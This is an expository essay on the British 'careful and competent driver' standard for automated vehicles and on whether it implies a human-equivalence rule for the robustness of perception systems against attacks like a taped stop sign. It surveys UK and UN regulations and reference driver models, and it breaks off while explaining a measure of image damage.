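# The competent human driver as a reference standard for the robustness of automated perception

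## The legal standard and its extension to perception

British courts judge how people drive by comparing them with an imaginary careful and competent driver. Since 2024, this driver has also been the safety standard for self-driving vehicles. Some machine vision researchers want to extend the standard to the vehicle's cameras and software, so that the vehicle should see whatever such a driver would see.

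In one troubling case, someone sticks a few strips of black and white tape on a stop sign. A driver sees a stop sign with tape on it and stops. A car that relies on a camera feeds the same view to a program trained on many thousands of pictures of signs, which classifies it as a speed limit sign. The person who placed the tape caused this error deliberately, by working out which patches of the sign most affect the program's calculation and covering them.

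The camera and the program belong to the car's *perception system*, the sensors and software that turn light, radar or laser returns into a description of the road. The taping is an *adversarial attack*, a deliberate change to a scene or a sensor signal meant to make the perception system misread it. Mud on the sign might cause the same misreading, but it isn't an attack because nobody put it there deliberately. The researchers' standard is the *human-equivalence rule*, which says that a perception system may be fooled only by what would also fool a careful and competent driver. A system that misreads the taped sign breaks the rule, since the driver read it without trouble. A system that obeys a well-made counterfeit sign in the wrong place does not, because the driver would have obeyed it too. One research proposal uses the idea as its title, "If a human can see it, so should your system".

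No statute contains this rule, although it sounds like a restatement of the law. How well it follows from existing statutes depends on how they use the concept of the careful and competent driver.

### The driver in British law

The comparison is much older than the vehicles. Under section 3ZA of the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives without due care and attention if, and only if, the driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. Section 2A brings in the same figure for the graver offence of dangerous driving, where the prosecution has more to prove: the driving fell far below that expectation, and it would have been obvious to a competent and careful driver that driving in that way was dangerous. (The 1988 Act and the UN texts put "competent" first, and the 2024 Act puts "careful" first. The order makes no difference here.)

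A court that applies these sections judges one piece of driving. Twenty years of clean driving are no defence for a motorist who went through a stop sign, because the question is what a careful and competent driver would have done at that junction on that day. Both sections also direct the court to consider the circumstances of which such a driver could be expected to be aware, and any others that the accused knew about. A motorist who missed a sign because a hedge had grown right over it therefore has a much stronger defence than one who missed a sign with some tape on it. British courts thus already apply something close to the human-equivalence rule to human drivers, case by case.

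The competent human driver is also a fairly demanding standard. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on the new safety rules, explains that the average driver is a lower standard, because the average includes people who have the skill but are not always careful, as well as those who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired.

### Three candidates and an Act

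The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years on the question of how self-driving vehicles should fit into this law, and published a joint report in January 2022. They had consulted on three possible standards:

1. the safety of a competent and careful human driver;
2. the safety of somebody who "does not cause a fault accident";
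3. greater safety, taken overall, than the average driver achieves.

According to the Department for Transport, everyone who replied agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on nothing beyond that. The Commissions left the choice of standard to politicians, recommending that legislation require the Secretary of State for Transport to publish one.

The candidate standards differ in kind as well as in strictness. "Safer than the average" is a statistical standard, measured by dividing crashes by miles driven. "Does not cause a fault accident" specifies an outcome but not how the driver achieves it. Only the competent and careful driver standard lets us describe what a driver would do at a particular junction, in front of a particular sign. It is hard to see how anyone would have arrived at the human-equivalence rule from a crash rate.

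In its policy paper *Connected and automated mobility 2025*, the government of the day chose the competent and careful driver as the standard. Of respondents to the proposal, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Some critics wanted a more ambitious standard. Others doubted that the vehicles could meet it, or that collisions would fall if they did. Many respondents asked what the phrase would mean for a machine, which is still a reasonable question.

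Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Section 1 sets a *self-driving test*. A vehicle satisfies it if it was designed or adapted with the intention that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and if that feature makes it capable of doing so safely and legally. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (Department for Transport, 2025), a call for evidence opened that December, explains that a vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is watching it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in at once. The test depends on place and circumstances, so a vehicle might pass for a motorway and fail for a town centre. A vehicle must pass the test to receive *authorisation*, the permission to drive on public roads without a driver. Authorisation is additional to *type approval*, the older procedure for showing that a vehicle model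 meets the technical rules.

Section 2 requires the Secretary of State to prepare a *statement of safety principles*, and section 1 requires the minister to have particular regard to that statement when deciding whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better with these vehicles than without them. Section 38 also requires the minister to assess every year how the self-driving fleet has performed, including how far its performance was consistent with the statement.

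### The draft statement of safety principles

The department published its draft on 17 June 2026, after a call for evidence in the summer of 2025. The Act allows a standard higher than the careful and competent driver, but the department decided not to set one. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent" to that driver and describes this as the minimum.

One reason given for not setting a higher standard is that, as industry respondents pointed out, no defined or measurable standard of "higher than careful and competent" exists. When other respondents tried to describe one, many of the behaviours they listed were also on the lists for ordinary careful driving. The other reason is that the draft UN regulation also uses the "careful and competent" benchmark, so a higher British one would probably add requirements for developers, slow authorisation and delay any safety benefit from the vehicles.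 Some respondents still thought "equivalent" was too low, while one worried that very cautious automated vehicles would provoke aggressive driving in the people behind them.

The department commissioned six workshops with members of the public in three places and found moderate support for the "careful and competent" benchmark. Support increased once participants understood that the phrase means better than average. Participants often found the phrase ambiguous. When asked what it meant, they talked about how a person drives and said very little about accident figures. One suggested using the advanced driving exam as the standard.

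The call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, so the department grouped the behaviours that respondents named under five headings: control of the vehicle; anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; dealing with other road users; and adapting to road conditions. Other agencies are taking a similar approach. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the British driving test, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles, to turn the driving examiners' assessment framework into a list of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority, RDW, is considering a similar assessment for automated lane keeping, and defines a careful and competent driver as someone proficient enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

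The department explicitly assumes that if a vehicle shows behaviours consistent with careful and competent drivers, automated vehicles collectively will be as safe as those drivers and the roads will be safer overall. This is plausible for ordinary driving, but it could fail under adversarial attacks, among other cases. A vehicle may show all of these behaviours on the test route and then lose one when someone alters the scene with tape.

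Of the ten principles in the draft, four bear directly on perception.

- Principle 3 asks vehicles to "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively", with action that is safe, timely and suited to the context. Detection is the perception system's whole job, so this is the principle that an undetected pedestrian or barrier would offend first.
- Principle 4 asks them to adapt to road and weather conditions, which includes recognising those conditions. A vehicle cannot slow down for fog that its sensors have not registered as fog.
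- Principle 9 confines autonomous driving to the limits for which the vehicle was designed. The vehicle has to recognise those limits, the capability of its own driving system among them, and have a strategy for the moment when it may exceed them. An adversarial attack is awkward here. A program that reports a speed limit with high confidence gives the rest of the vehicle no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.
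- Principle 10 asks for designs that take account of the territory. When somebody judges safety by comparison with human drivers, or from data about them, the comparison has to come from comparable places and circumstances, and the drivers have to represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

Principle 10 comes closest in the draft to a rule about which people an experiment should use as the human comparison. Volunteers who glance at altered pictures on a screen at home may not be the people the department has in mind. Principle 1, on traffic law, covers signage, so it also applies when a car misreads the taped stop sign and drives through it, whatever caused the misreading.

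The principles apply to the vehicle's behaviour, so the camera's output matters only through its effect on the driving. If the program misreads the taped sign but a stored map marks the junction as a stop, the car still stops, and nobody watching it would know that the program had misread the sign.

Some respondents wanted the statement to set a numerical standard, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance level with the safest few per cent of them. The department rejected this for several reasons. Proving that a vehicle met such a standard would take a very large amount of driving, and no self-driving vehicles yet operate at scale in Great Britain, so trials and pilots will not yield statistically meaningful results in the short to medium term. Choosing a benchmark is also difficult, because safety varies between types of road and official statistics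 may not cover the full range of collisions. Some police forces have had trouble collecting the data, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late, because the minister must decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has a collision record.

These are good reasons against a target for collisions. They are much weaker against a target for perception alone, which a laboratory could test before authorisation, in simulation or on a track, using any number of altered signs. It would still be difficult to decide where to set the benchmark. But the draft does not consider such a target, so it should not be read as rejecting one.

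The statement is still a draft and is not yet binding. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), Simon Lightwood, the minister who announced it, told Parliament that the consultation would stay open until September 2026 and that the final text would come before Parliament for approval the following year, "subject to the outcome of the consultation". In the autumn, the technology trade association techUK submitted a response that supported "careful and competent", the reliance on behaviours and the absence of numerical targets. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the department will next analyse the responses, and a further consultation on the wider framework should follow around the turn of the year.

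### The United Nations regulation

British officials rely heavily on the UN benchmark, but it is not yet in force. Many reports in the summer of 2026 gave the impression that it was, or nearly was.

Most of the technical rules for new vehicles in Britain come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The forum adopted its rules on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that there were two votes on identical sets of rules. In one, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part and agreed unanimously. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a separate 1998 agreement.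 Under the 1958 agreement, according to the law-firm summary in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, it is a template, and each country decides whether to write it into domestic law.

Under the 1958 treaty, the parties can still object to a regulation after the vote in Geneva. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), issued on 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. The statement in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the rules would take effect in roughly one month contradicts the notice and is unreliable.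 A blocking minority looks unlikely after a unanimous vote, but in October 2026 the regulation is still pending.

The legal standard is, in substance, that an automated driving system should be no less safe than a competent and careful human driver, "as a general concept". That qualification is important. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A *safety case* is a structured argument, with claims and supporting evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Because the manufacturer writes the safety case and an authority then reviews it, the manufacturer is also the first to define what a competent and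 careful driver is.

How much freedom this leaves will depend on a guidance document still in preparation. On 31 May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and that they might do so in more than one way, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could use a *reference driver model*, a set of equations or behaviours that stands in for the human driver in a test, or work from a list of behaviours, as the British draft does. A fuller version of the wording, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the driver as a technology-neutral comparator and does not presume that any one approach is better than the others. The forum will consider the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on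 Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

One manufacturer could include the human-equivalence rule in its safety case and another could leave it out, and both might satisfy the regulation. Much would depend on the authority's audit. According to Inside Global Tech, regulators are to check that the manufacturer's analysis of driving scenarios covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Someone will have to decide whether those conditions include a person using tape to mislead the perception system. Researchers who know how little tape this takes would probably say they do.

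### From a level of safety to a rule about perception

The 2024 Act requires a level of safety from authorised vehicles in general and contains no rule about taped signs. Deriving the human-equivalence rule from that requirement takes further steps of reasoning.

The Act requires vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent drivers. Such a driver reads the taped sign and stops, so a vehicle that drives on has acted less safely at that junction than the driver would have. If the standard applies to each junction separately, the vehicle has failed to meet it, and if misreading the sign caused the failure, the perception system should have read it correctly.

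The condition about junctions is the doubtful part. A vehicle can meet an overall safety standard while being worse than people in a few situations, provided it makes up for this in many others. The evidence that the Department for Transport cites also measures overall safety. Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, reports 85% fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The department cautiously takes this as a sign that such vehicles do better on average than the average human driver, and notes that the evidence comes from one operator and from outside the United Kingdom. If people seldom tape signs, these figures would look the same whether or not the cars could read a taped sign.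 A fleet might therefore clear the Act's standard by a wide margin and still fail the human-equivalence rule on every altered sign in a laboratory.

The legal standard for a vehicle also does not strictly carry over to its perception system. The Act tests whether a vehicle can travel safely by means of a feature, and it treats that feature as a whole. A vehicle whose camera has failed may still travel safely using a stored map or a second sensor. The human-equivalence rule, however, applies to the perception system by itself. Engineers may have excellent reasons for this, since the map will sometimes be out of date, but those reasons do not come from the Act.

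Still, the inference is not arbitrary. The 1988 Act applies the standard of the careful and competent driver to individual pieces of driving, and a court would not accept the argument that the accused stops at most signs. In 2024 Parliament used the same standard to define a level of safety. The human-equivalence rule in effect returns it to its older use. The department also allows for this use, since it expects the behaviours in the draft to help the minister judge whether a vehicle already on the road met the standard in a particular collision or piece of driving. A regulator who used them this way would assess the case of the taped sign much as a magistrate would.

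The rule that a system may be fooled only by what would fool a careful driver also implies that the system may be fooled by those things. The Act supports this permission less than it supports the restriction. A court might excuse a human motorist who could not have seen the sign. But the Act's standard is safety equivalent to or higher than the driver's, and the draft describes a minimum, so neither guarantees a manufacturer that a failure is acceptable whenever a person would also have failed.

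### What the cyber security rules cover

An altered sign is an attack, so the rules on attacks might cover it. The department considered including principles on cyber resilience and explainability in the draft statement, but left both out because it judged that they fit better in other parts of the framework. For its thinking on cyber security, it refers readers to the December 2025 call for evidence.

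The relevant part of that document follows the chapters on approval, insurance and incident investigation and takes up about two pages. It begins by describing security as "a key component of safety", then raises the concern that more links to the outside world give attackers more ways into a vehicle, and that a hostile agent might take control of a vehicle designed to be driven remotely. The 2024 Act allows the government to require those responsible for self-driving vehicles to maintain appropriate controls throughout the vehicle's life. The Department for Transport plans to base these duties on two existing UN regulations, No. 155 on cyber security and No. 156 on software updates.

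The cyber security part does not address manipulated sensors. It mentions perception systems once, in a question about which aspects of security matter when licensing companies that run journeys with no driver on board, where "perception systems" is one of six items listed. The surrounding text concerns equipment added or adapted for remote operation, which does not obviously include a correctly working camera that views a sign altered with tape. Elsewhere, in the pages on incident investigation, the department gives "a sensor misread" as an example of an unsafe operation that statutory inspectors could look into. That would apply whether the cause was mud or deliberate manipulation, but the inspectors would look into it only after the event.

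UN Regulation No. 155, which covers vehicle cyber security, is already part of British law for new models. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) announced the statutory instrument that brought it into type approval, with 1 June 2026 as the first compulsory date for new vehicle types. Complete vehicles follow on 1 June 2027, according to the timetable in the Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme* (2025). Manufacturers must reduce potential threats through the design of the vehicle, watch for new ones and respond to attacks. To win approval, they document how they do this in what the regulation's title calls a "cyber security management system", and an assessor examines the documents and interviews the staff responsible. The department calls the approach process-focused and very different from conventional vehicle regulation. It depends on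 the manufacturer to identify the risk and show that it has dealt with it, whereas a conventional rule on brakes specifies a stopping distance.

The regulation addresses false signals. In June 2023 the World Forum approved a supplement, by 35 votes to none, to improve the regulation's explanations and examples of *spoofing* threats (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2023). Spoofing means passing off a false signal as a genuine one. A common example is a fake satellite signal that makes a receiver miscalculate its position. Shining a laser into a vehicle's laser scanner to create an obstacle that is not there is very similar, and a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the regulation does not cover it. The taped sign is harder to classify because the attacker sends no signal to the car and does not touch it. The light reaching the lens is genuine light from a real sign. Two competent assessors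 could disagree about whether the manufacturer's risk assessment should treat the sign as a threat to the vehicle's cyber security or as one more odd thing that a vehicle may meet on the road.

The department seems aware that the fit may be imperfect. It accepts that some of the cyber risks of automated vehicles differ from those of conventional ones, and in its call for evidence it asks whether any aspects specific to automated vehicles fall outside Regulations 155 and 156. Altered signs would be a good example. techUK has asked the department to publish a map showing where the framework deals with each major public concern, including cyber resilience, so that nobody mistakes an omission from the statement for "absence of protection". A taped sign would appear in two places on that map, but neither is certain to cover it. Principles 1 and 3 of the draft cover the car's response to the sign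 if testers think of taping one, and Regulation 155 covers the person who applied the tape if the manufacturer counts that person as an attacker.

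## What existing driver models assume about seeing

Regulators and developers have quantified the competent and careful driver mostly for one kind of event, in which another vehicle makes a sudden maneuver and the driver has a second or two to brake. Their reference driver models define precisely how quickly the driver reacts but include much less detail about what the driver sees, which is what matters for a stop sign with tape on it.

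### The simulated driver in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane-keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. These systems must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Annex 3 counts a collision as preventable if a simulated competent and careful driver would have avoided it. Automated systems are also expected to avoid some collisions that the simulated driver does not.

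The annex offers two driver models as guidance. The first has four steps for a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves abruptly in front.

1. Every car wanders a little within its lane, so the simulated driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. This is the point at which the driver perceives a risk.
2. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
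3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
4. The deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there. (It reaches 0.85 g if the two vehicles fully overlap.)

For the driver to see a danger, the *time to collision* (the gap between the cars divided by their closing speed) must also be below 2 seconds.

Suppose that a car is doing 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s. In the next lane, 17 m ahead, a car doing 40 km/h starts to drift across at 1 m/s. With the annex's values, the cut-in goes like this:

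| Event | Time since the drift began | Distance travelled by the rear car | Gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other car starts to drift | 0 s | 0 m | 17.0 m |
| Driver perceives a risk | 0.38 s | 6.3 m | 14.9 m |
| Driver finishes evaluating | 0.78 s | 12.9 m | 12.7 m |
| Braking starts | 1.53 s | 25.4 m | 8.5 m |
| Braking reaches full force | 2.13 s | 35.0 m | 5.6 m |
| Speeds match | 2.56 s | 40.5 m | 4.9 m |

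The driver covers 19.2 m between perceiving the risk and starting to brake. That is over two thirds of the minimum following distance at this speed, which is 26.7 m in the original version of the regulation, as reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria. The cars do not touch, so this cut-in counts as preventable. If the slower car had started to drift less than about 12 m ahead, the cars would have touched, and the system could have crashed without failing the test.

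The annex lists lighting, weather and the visibility of lane markings among the details a tester may add to a scenario. None of them changes the 0.4 seconds, so the simulated driver perceives a dark car at dusk in heavy rain as quickly as a white one at noon.

### The fuzzy safety model

The second model in the annex, the fuzzy safety model, comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and represents a driver who anticipates. The centre's paper *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that both models separate preventable from unpreventable scenarios, but they can classify the same scenario differently.

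The fuzzy model begins with a check on sideways movement. There is a risk if the other car is ahead, slower and moving closer, and if it would arrive in the driver's path before the driver has had time to get past it, with a tenth of a second to spare. The model then compares the gap with two distances, in metres, where *v* is the driver's speed and *u* the other car's speed in metres per second:

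safe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/8 − *u*²/14 + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/12 − *u*²/14

The safe and unsafe distances are both the room the driver would need if the car in front braked as hard as it could, at 7 m/s². Both assume that the driver reacts after 0.75 seconds, then brakes comfortably at 4 m/s² for the safe distance or hard at 6 m/s² for the unsafe one. The model subtracts 2 m from the actual gap as a reserve and converts the result into a score, which is 0 above the safe distance, 1 below the unsafe distance and proportionate in between. The model is called "fuzzy" because of this sliding scale. The driver brakes at 4 m/s² multiplied by the score. If a collision is imminent even with the car in front holding its speed, a second score raises the braking towards 6 m/s².

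In the cut-in at 60 km/h, the safe distance is 40.4 m and the unsafe distance 26.8 m, so a gap of 17 m scores 1. With cars of ordinary size in lanes 3.5 m wide, the sideways check also shows a risk as soon as the drift begins. Braking therefore starts after 12.5 m of travel, half the distance in the first model, and comfortable braking leaves about 8 m between the cars. If the same drift starts only 11 m ahead, only the first model's driver hits the other car. A manufacturer whose system crashed in that scene could call the crash unpreventable under the first model, but it would count as a failure under the second.

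Both models take the positions and speeds of the vehicles as given. Their drivers never misjudge a distance, and neither set of equations represents looking at the other car and deciding what it is.

### A test against real drivers

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, asked whether the two simulated drivers behave like competent and careful people. Their cases came from an American study that used cameras and radar on vehicles to record the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. They and an earlier project narrowed 685 dangerous cut-ins, nearly all near-crashes, to 38 in which the driver had braked rather than steered, because the UN models can only brake.

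The researchers replayed each event with a model in place of the real driver. They reconstructed the paths of both cars, removed the real driver's braking and kept that driver's car at constant speed until one of the models braked. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in crashes that the real drivers had avoided.

The first UN model did worse than the human drivers. It never braked in four events, none of which led to a crash. In the other 34, it braked later than the human driver 79% of the time, with a median difference of half a second across the set, and it crashed three times. All three crashes involved a car that moved across quickly. That fits the model's design, because its delay is the same whatever the other car's speed, so a faster car is further into the lane when the delay ends. The real drivers usually started braking while the other car was still wholly in its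 own lane.

The fuzzy model had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the human driver in 74% of the 38 events. The median difference across all 38 was 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues point out that a benchmark can be too good in this way. A driver model that slows at every small wobble may avoid crashes that no competent human could, and the legal standard for automated vehicles would then be higher than the one for human drivers.

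The weight these results deserve depends on who the real drivers were. Two thirds were under 35, and the selection could have favoured safer or riskier drivers. The researchers think the sample is closer to average or slightly below-average drivers than to competent and careful ones. If so, the finding against the first model is stronger than it looks, because the model braked later than these drivers, and a competent driver should have braked earlier than they did.

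The study is much less informative about seeing. It excluded events attributed to distraction in the recorded notes, and a driver who missed the other car would seldom have braked hard enough to trigger the recording. Annotators drew boxes around the other car in the video by hand to give the models its path, so a person had identified the car before either model had to react to it.

### Waymo's attentive driver

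Olleja and colleagues found that both UN models lacked urgency, the tendency of people to react faster when a situation develops faster. Waymo had already built a reference driver around this tendency. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) call this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It is sober and always looking at whatever is about to cause a conflict. They note that no human driver performs at this level, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

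In real traffic it is often hard to tell when a driver's reaction time should start. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), a paper from the same line of work, measures it from the first surprising evidence that the driver needs to respond, where surprise means a violated expectation about something outside the car, such as another road user's behaviour. NIEON's response time is a linear function of how long the surprising event takes to unfold, with a slope and an intercept fitted to people who had their eyes on the road. In an example from Waymo (2022), the driver reacts quickly when the car in front brakes abruptly, and more slowly when the situation develops more slowly. Lowering the intercept is roughly like choosing a quicker percentile of the population, and Waymo sets it lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

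After the response time, NIEON resembles the first UN model. According to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), both increase the braking at a constant rate up to a maximum, but NIEON can also steer. It steers unrealistically well, because the simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a person would have to choose one before knowing the outcome.

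To pass, Waymo's system must do at least as well as NIEON on collisions and serious injuries within each group of related scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of both in reconstructed fatal crashes. In 16 conflicts that another road user started, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and Waymo's system reduced it by 93%. These are the company's own simulations, but they suggest that NIEON is a demanding benchmark for reactions.

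The comparison treats perception differently for Waymo's system and for the NIEON driver model. Waymo's system works from recorded or simulated sensor data, including noise, because Kusano and colleagues consider perception especially important in such tests. They vary factors such as low sun and hidden objects. NIEON's response time depends on when the surprising event begins and how fast it develops, and its formula has no term for glare. Applying the model sometimes takes expert judgement, so an engineer could time the response from a later point when a parked van hides a pedestrian. This would delay the modelled driver's response without making the driver any less certain of seeing a pedestrian.

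In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor called ReD, short for Reference Driver, which it describes as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver" (Waymo, 2026). Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* reports that the company compares it to a crash test dummy. The science behind ReD is in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology and Waymo. This model comes much closer than the others to describing human sight.

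The model's simulated driver receives the angle that the other vehicle takes up in its field of view and the rate at which that angle grows, which psychologists call *looming*, rather than distances and speeds. For a vehicle of width *w* at distance *d*, the angle is roughly *w*/*d*. If the gap closes at speed *s*, the angle grows at roughly *ws*/*d*². At the same closing speed, a car therefore looms nine times faster at 20 m than at 60 m. The simulated driver cannot detect looming below a certain rate, which is one reason it may notice late that a distant car has braked. At long range, a small error in the angle also causes a large error in the estimated distance.

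The modelled driver then imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that obey the rules of the road, so it expects an oncoming car to stay in its lane. When the car leaves its lane, the driver stops relying on that expectation and accumulates evidence against its current plan until it chooses a new one. Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing the centre line. They then tested it, with the same settings, on a third, a car turning into the driver's path at a junction.

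So this driver can misjudge how far away a vehicle is and what it will do next, but the uncertainty that Schumann and colleagues describe is always about a vehicle. The geometry also depends on the object being a vehicle, since turning an angle into a distance requires some idea of the object's width. A driver who mistook a picture of a car on the back of a lorry for a real car would start from the wrong width and get the distance wrong before looming entered the calculation.

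### Glare, rain and dirty sensors

ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety tests, describes two ways to set a test objective, which Kusano and colleagues quote from its draft. A developer can put a ceiling on how often the system behaves hazardously, for example less than once in a given number of hours, or require the system to prevent every accident that a reference model of a competent and careful driver would have prevented. The choice matters a good deal in bad viewing conditions, because a ceiling applies to hazardous behaviour whatever its cause, including a camera blinded by the sun, whereas with a reference model the system can be compared only with the abilities written into that model.

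The standard and the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's framework both classify glare, rain and dirt on a sensor as *perception disturbances*, separate from the disturbances that other traffic causes. The regulation does not give reasons for the first UN model's values, so Olleja and colleagues refer readers to the association's framework for the background.

Regulation 157 makes a similar separation. Its driver models sit in an annex on "traffic disturbance critical scenarios", while missed and false detections come under "operational safety" in Annex 4, along with fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. For operational safety, the manufacturer documents how the design copes, and the approval authority examines the documents and makes spot checks. Annex 4 does refer to a human driver when it defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of "a competently and carefully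 driven manual vehicle". This definition compares total risk, and doesn't specify how far a careful driver can see in fog or how often low sun keeps such a driver from seeing a pedestrian.

Attacks fit this arrangement badly. Annex 4 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and errors by other road users, and an assessor might stretch misuse to include a tape attack. Even then, the assessor would have no figure for human performance to compare with the camera's.

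### Driving examiners and the eyesight test

The British and Dutch authorities instead judge the vehicle much as an examiner judges a learner. The British testing and certification agencies derived a set of competencies from the driving test. The Department for Transport says these will first help officials assess applications for the special orders that commercial pilot schemes need, and it expects them to support full authorisation later. In the Netherlands, assessors compare the vehicle with RDW's benchmark, a driver fit for examiner training, in several categories taken from human driving standards.

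An examiner infers from a proper stop that the candidate saw the sign, and perception enters these benchmarks in the same indirect way. They have one advantage over the equations, which is that an examiner riding in the car is a competent driver looking at the same road. If the car drives past a taped stop sign that the examiner can read, the examiner will record a fault. This is very nearly the human-equivalence rule, applied by a single observer who is paying unusually close attention. It works only if there is a taped sign on the route, and it does not measure how many other careful drivers would have read the sign.

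Britain also tests drivers' sight directly. A candidate for the practical driving test has to read the number plate of a parked car from 20 metres, with glasses if necessary. The test is crude, but it is the only benchmark here in which a person has to identify something and is marked right or wrong. It sets a minimum standard for eyesight but does not measure what people who pass still misidentify. Software that reads number plates would pass easily but might still mistake a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign.

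### Why a reaction time cannot show who is fooled

The driver in these models, as described by their developers and the UN text, never mistakes one object for another. The UN models give the driver the position of every vehicle. The NIEON driver is by definition looking at the right thing, and the ReD driver can misjudge a vehicle's distance but does not doubt that it is a vehicle. The behavioural benchmarks describe good driving and leave the examiner to judge the errors that good drivers make.

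This simplification is reasonable for the models' original purpose. A motorist on a clear motorway very rarely mistakes a lorry for something else, and the outcome of a cut-in depends on how soon the motorist brakes. The simplification fails when only an object's appearance has changed, because these models calculate a braking time from movements. Tape on a stop sign does not change any movement, so a model must give the same output for the clean sign and the taped one, whether or not people read the taped sign correctly.

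A tester who used such a model in an attack anyway would in effect be comparing the car with a driver whom no disguise can fool. If the car were fooled by tape that people see through, the test would correctly count this as a failure, though only by luck. But it would also count it as a failure if the car obeyed a well-made counterfeit sign, which the human-equivalence rule would excuse because the sign would fool a human driver too.

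Lengthening the delays would not help either. If the first UN driver had two seconds of evaluation instead of 0.4 when the view is poor, it would still reach the right answer, only later. No reaction time can represent a driver who believes a counterfeit sign and responds to it promptly.

Regulation 157 contains one clause about recognition. After a collision, the system must respond if national traffic rules require it and if a competent and careful human driver could be expected to recognise that the collision had happened. Annex 3 has no model for this recognition, so somebody has to judge whether such a driver would have noticed the collision.

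The timing models would become useful for assessing perception if that judgement were quantified. With the first UN model's delays and braking, a car at 60 km/h needs about 42 m to stop. If experiments showed that careful drivers recognise a partly disguised barrier from 60 m, an automated car that hit it would have failed where those drivers would have stopped. If they recognised it only from 30 m, they would have hit it too. The equations give the stopping distance, but the recognition distance has to be measured in experiments with people.

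## Measuring how much image change people tolerate

Software engineering already has a method for measuring how much image change people tolerate. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) began with the requirement that if changes in an image do not affect a person's decision, they should not affect the machine's either. To make this testable, they damaged photographs by varying amounts in eight ways, including frost and blur, and measured how much damage people tolerated before they recognised less. Within this *human-tolerated range*, the software had to do as well on damaged photographs as on undamaged ones.

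Earlier robustness tests mostly used either image changes that people could barely see or a range of visible changes that nobody had checked against human vision. Hu and colleagues believe they were the first to derive the range from experiments on people.

### A scale for image damage

The same setting in image-editing software can do very different amounts of damage. Brightening a dark photograph makes a car easier to see, while brightening an already bright one by the same amount makes it harder. The researchers therefore needed a scale for the damage itself. They call it *visual change*, write it Δv, and calculate it by comparing the altered picture with the original:

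Δv = 0, if the change is invisible or improves the picture

Δv = 1 − VIF, otherwise

*Visual information fidelity* (VIF) estimates how much of the original picture's information a person can still extract from the altered one. It is above 1 when the alteration improves the picture. A separate measure, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, determines whether a change is visible.

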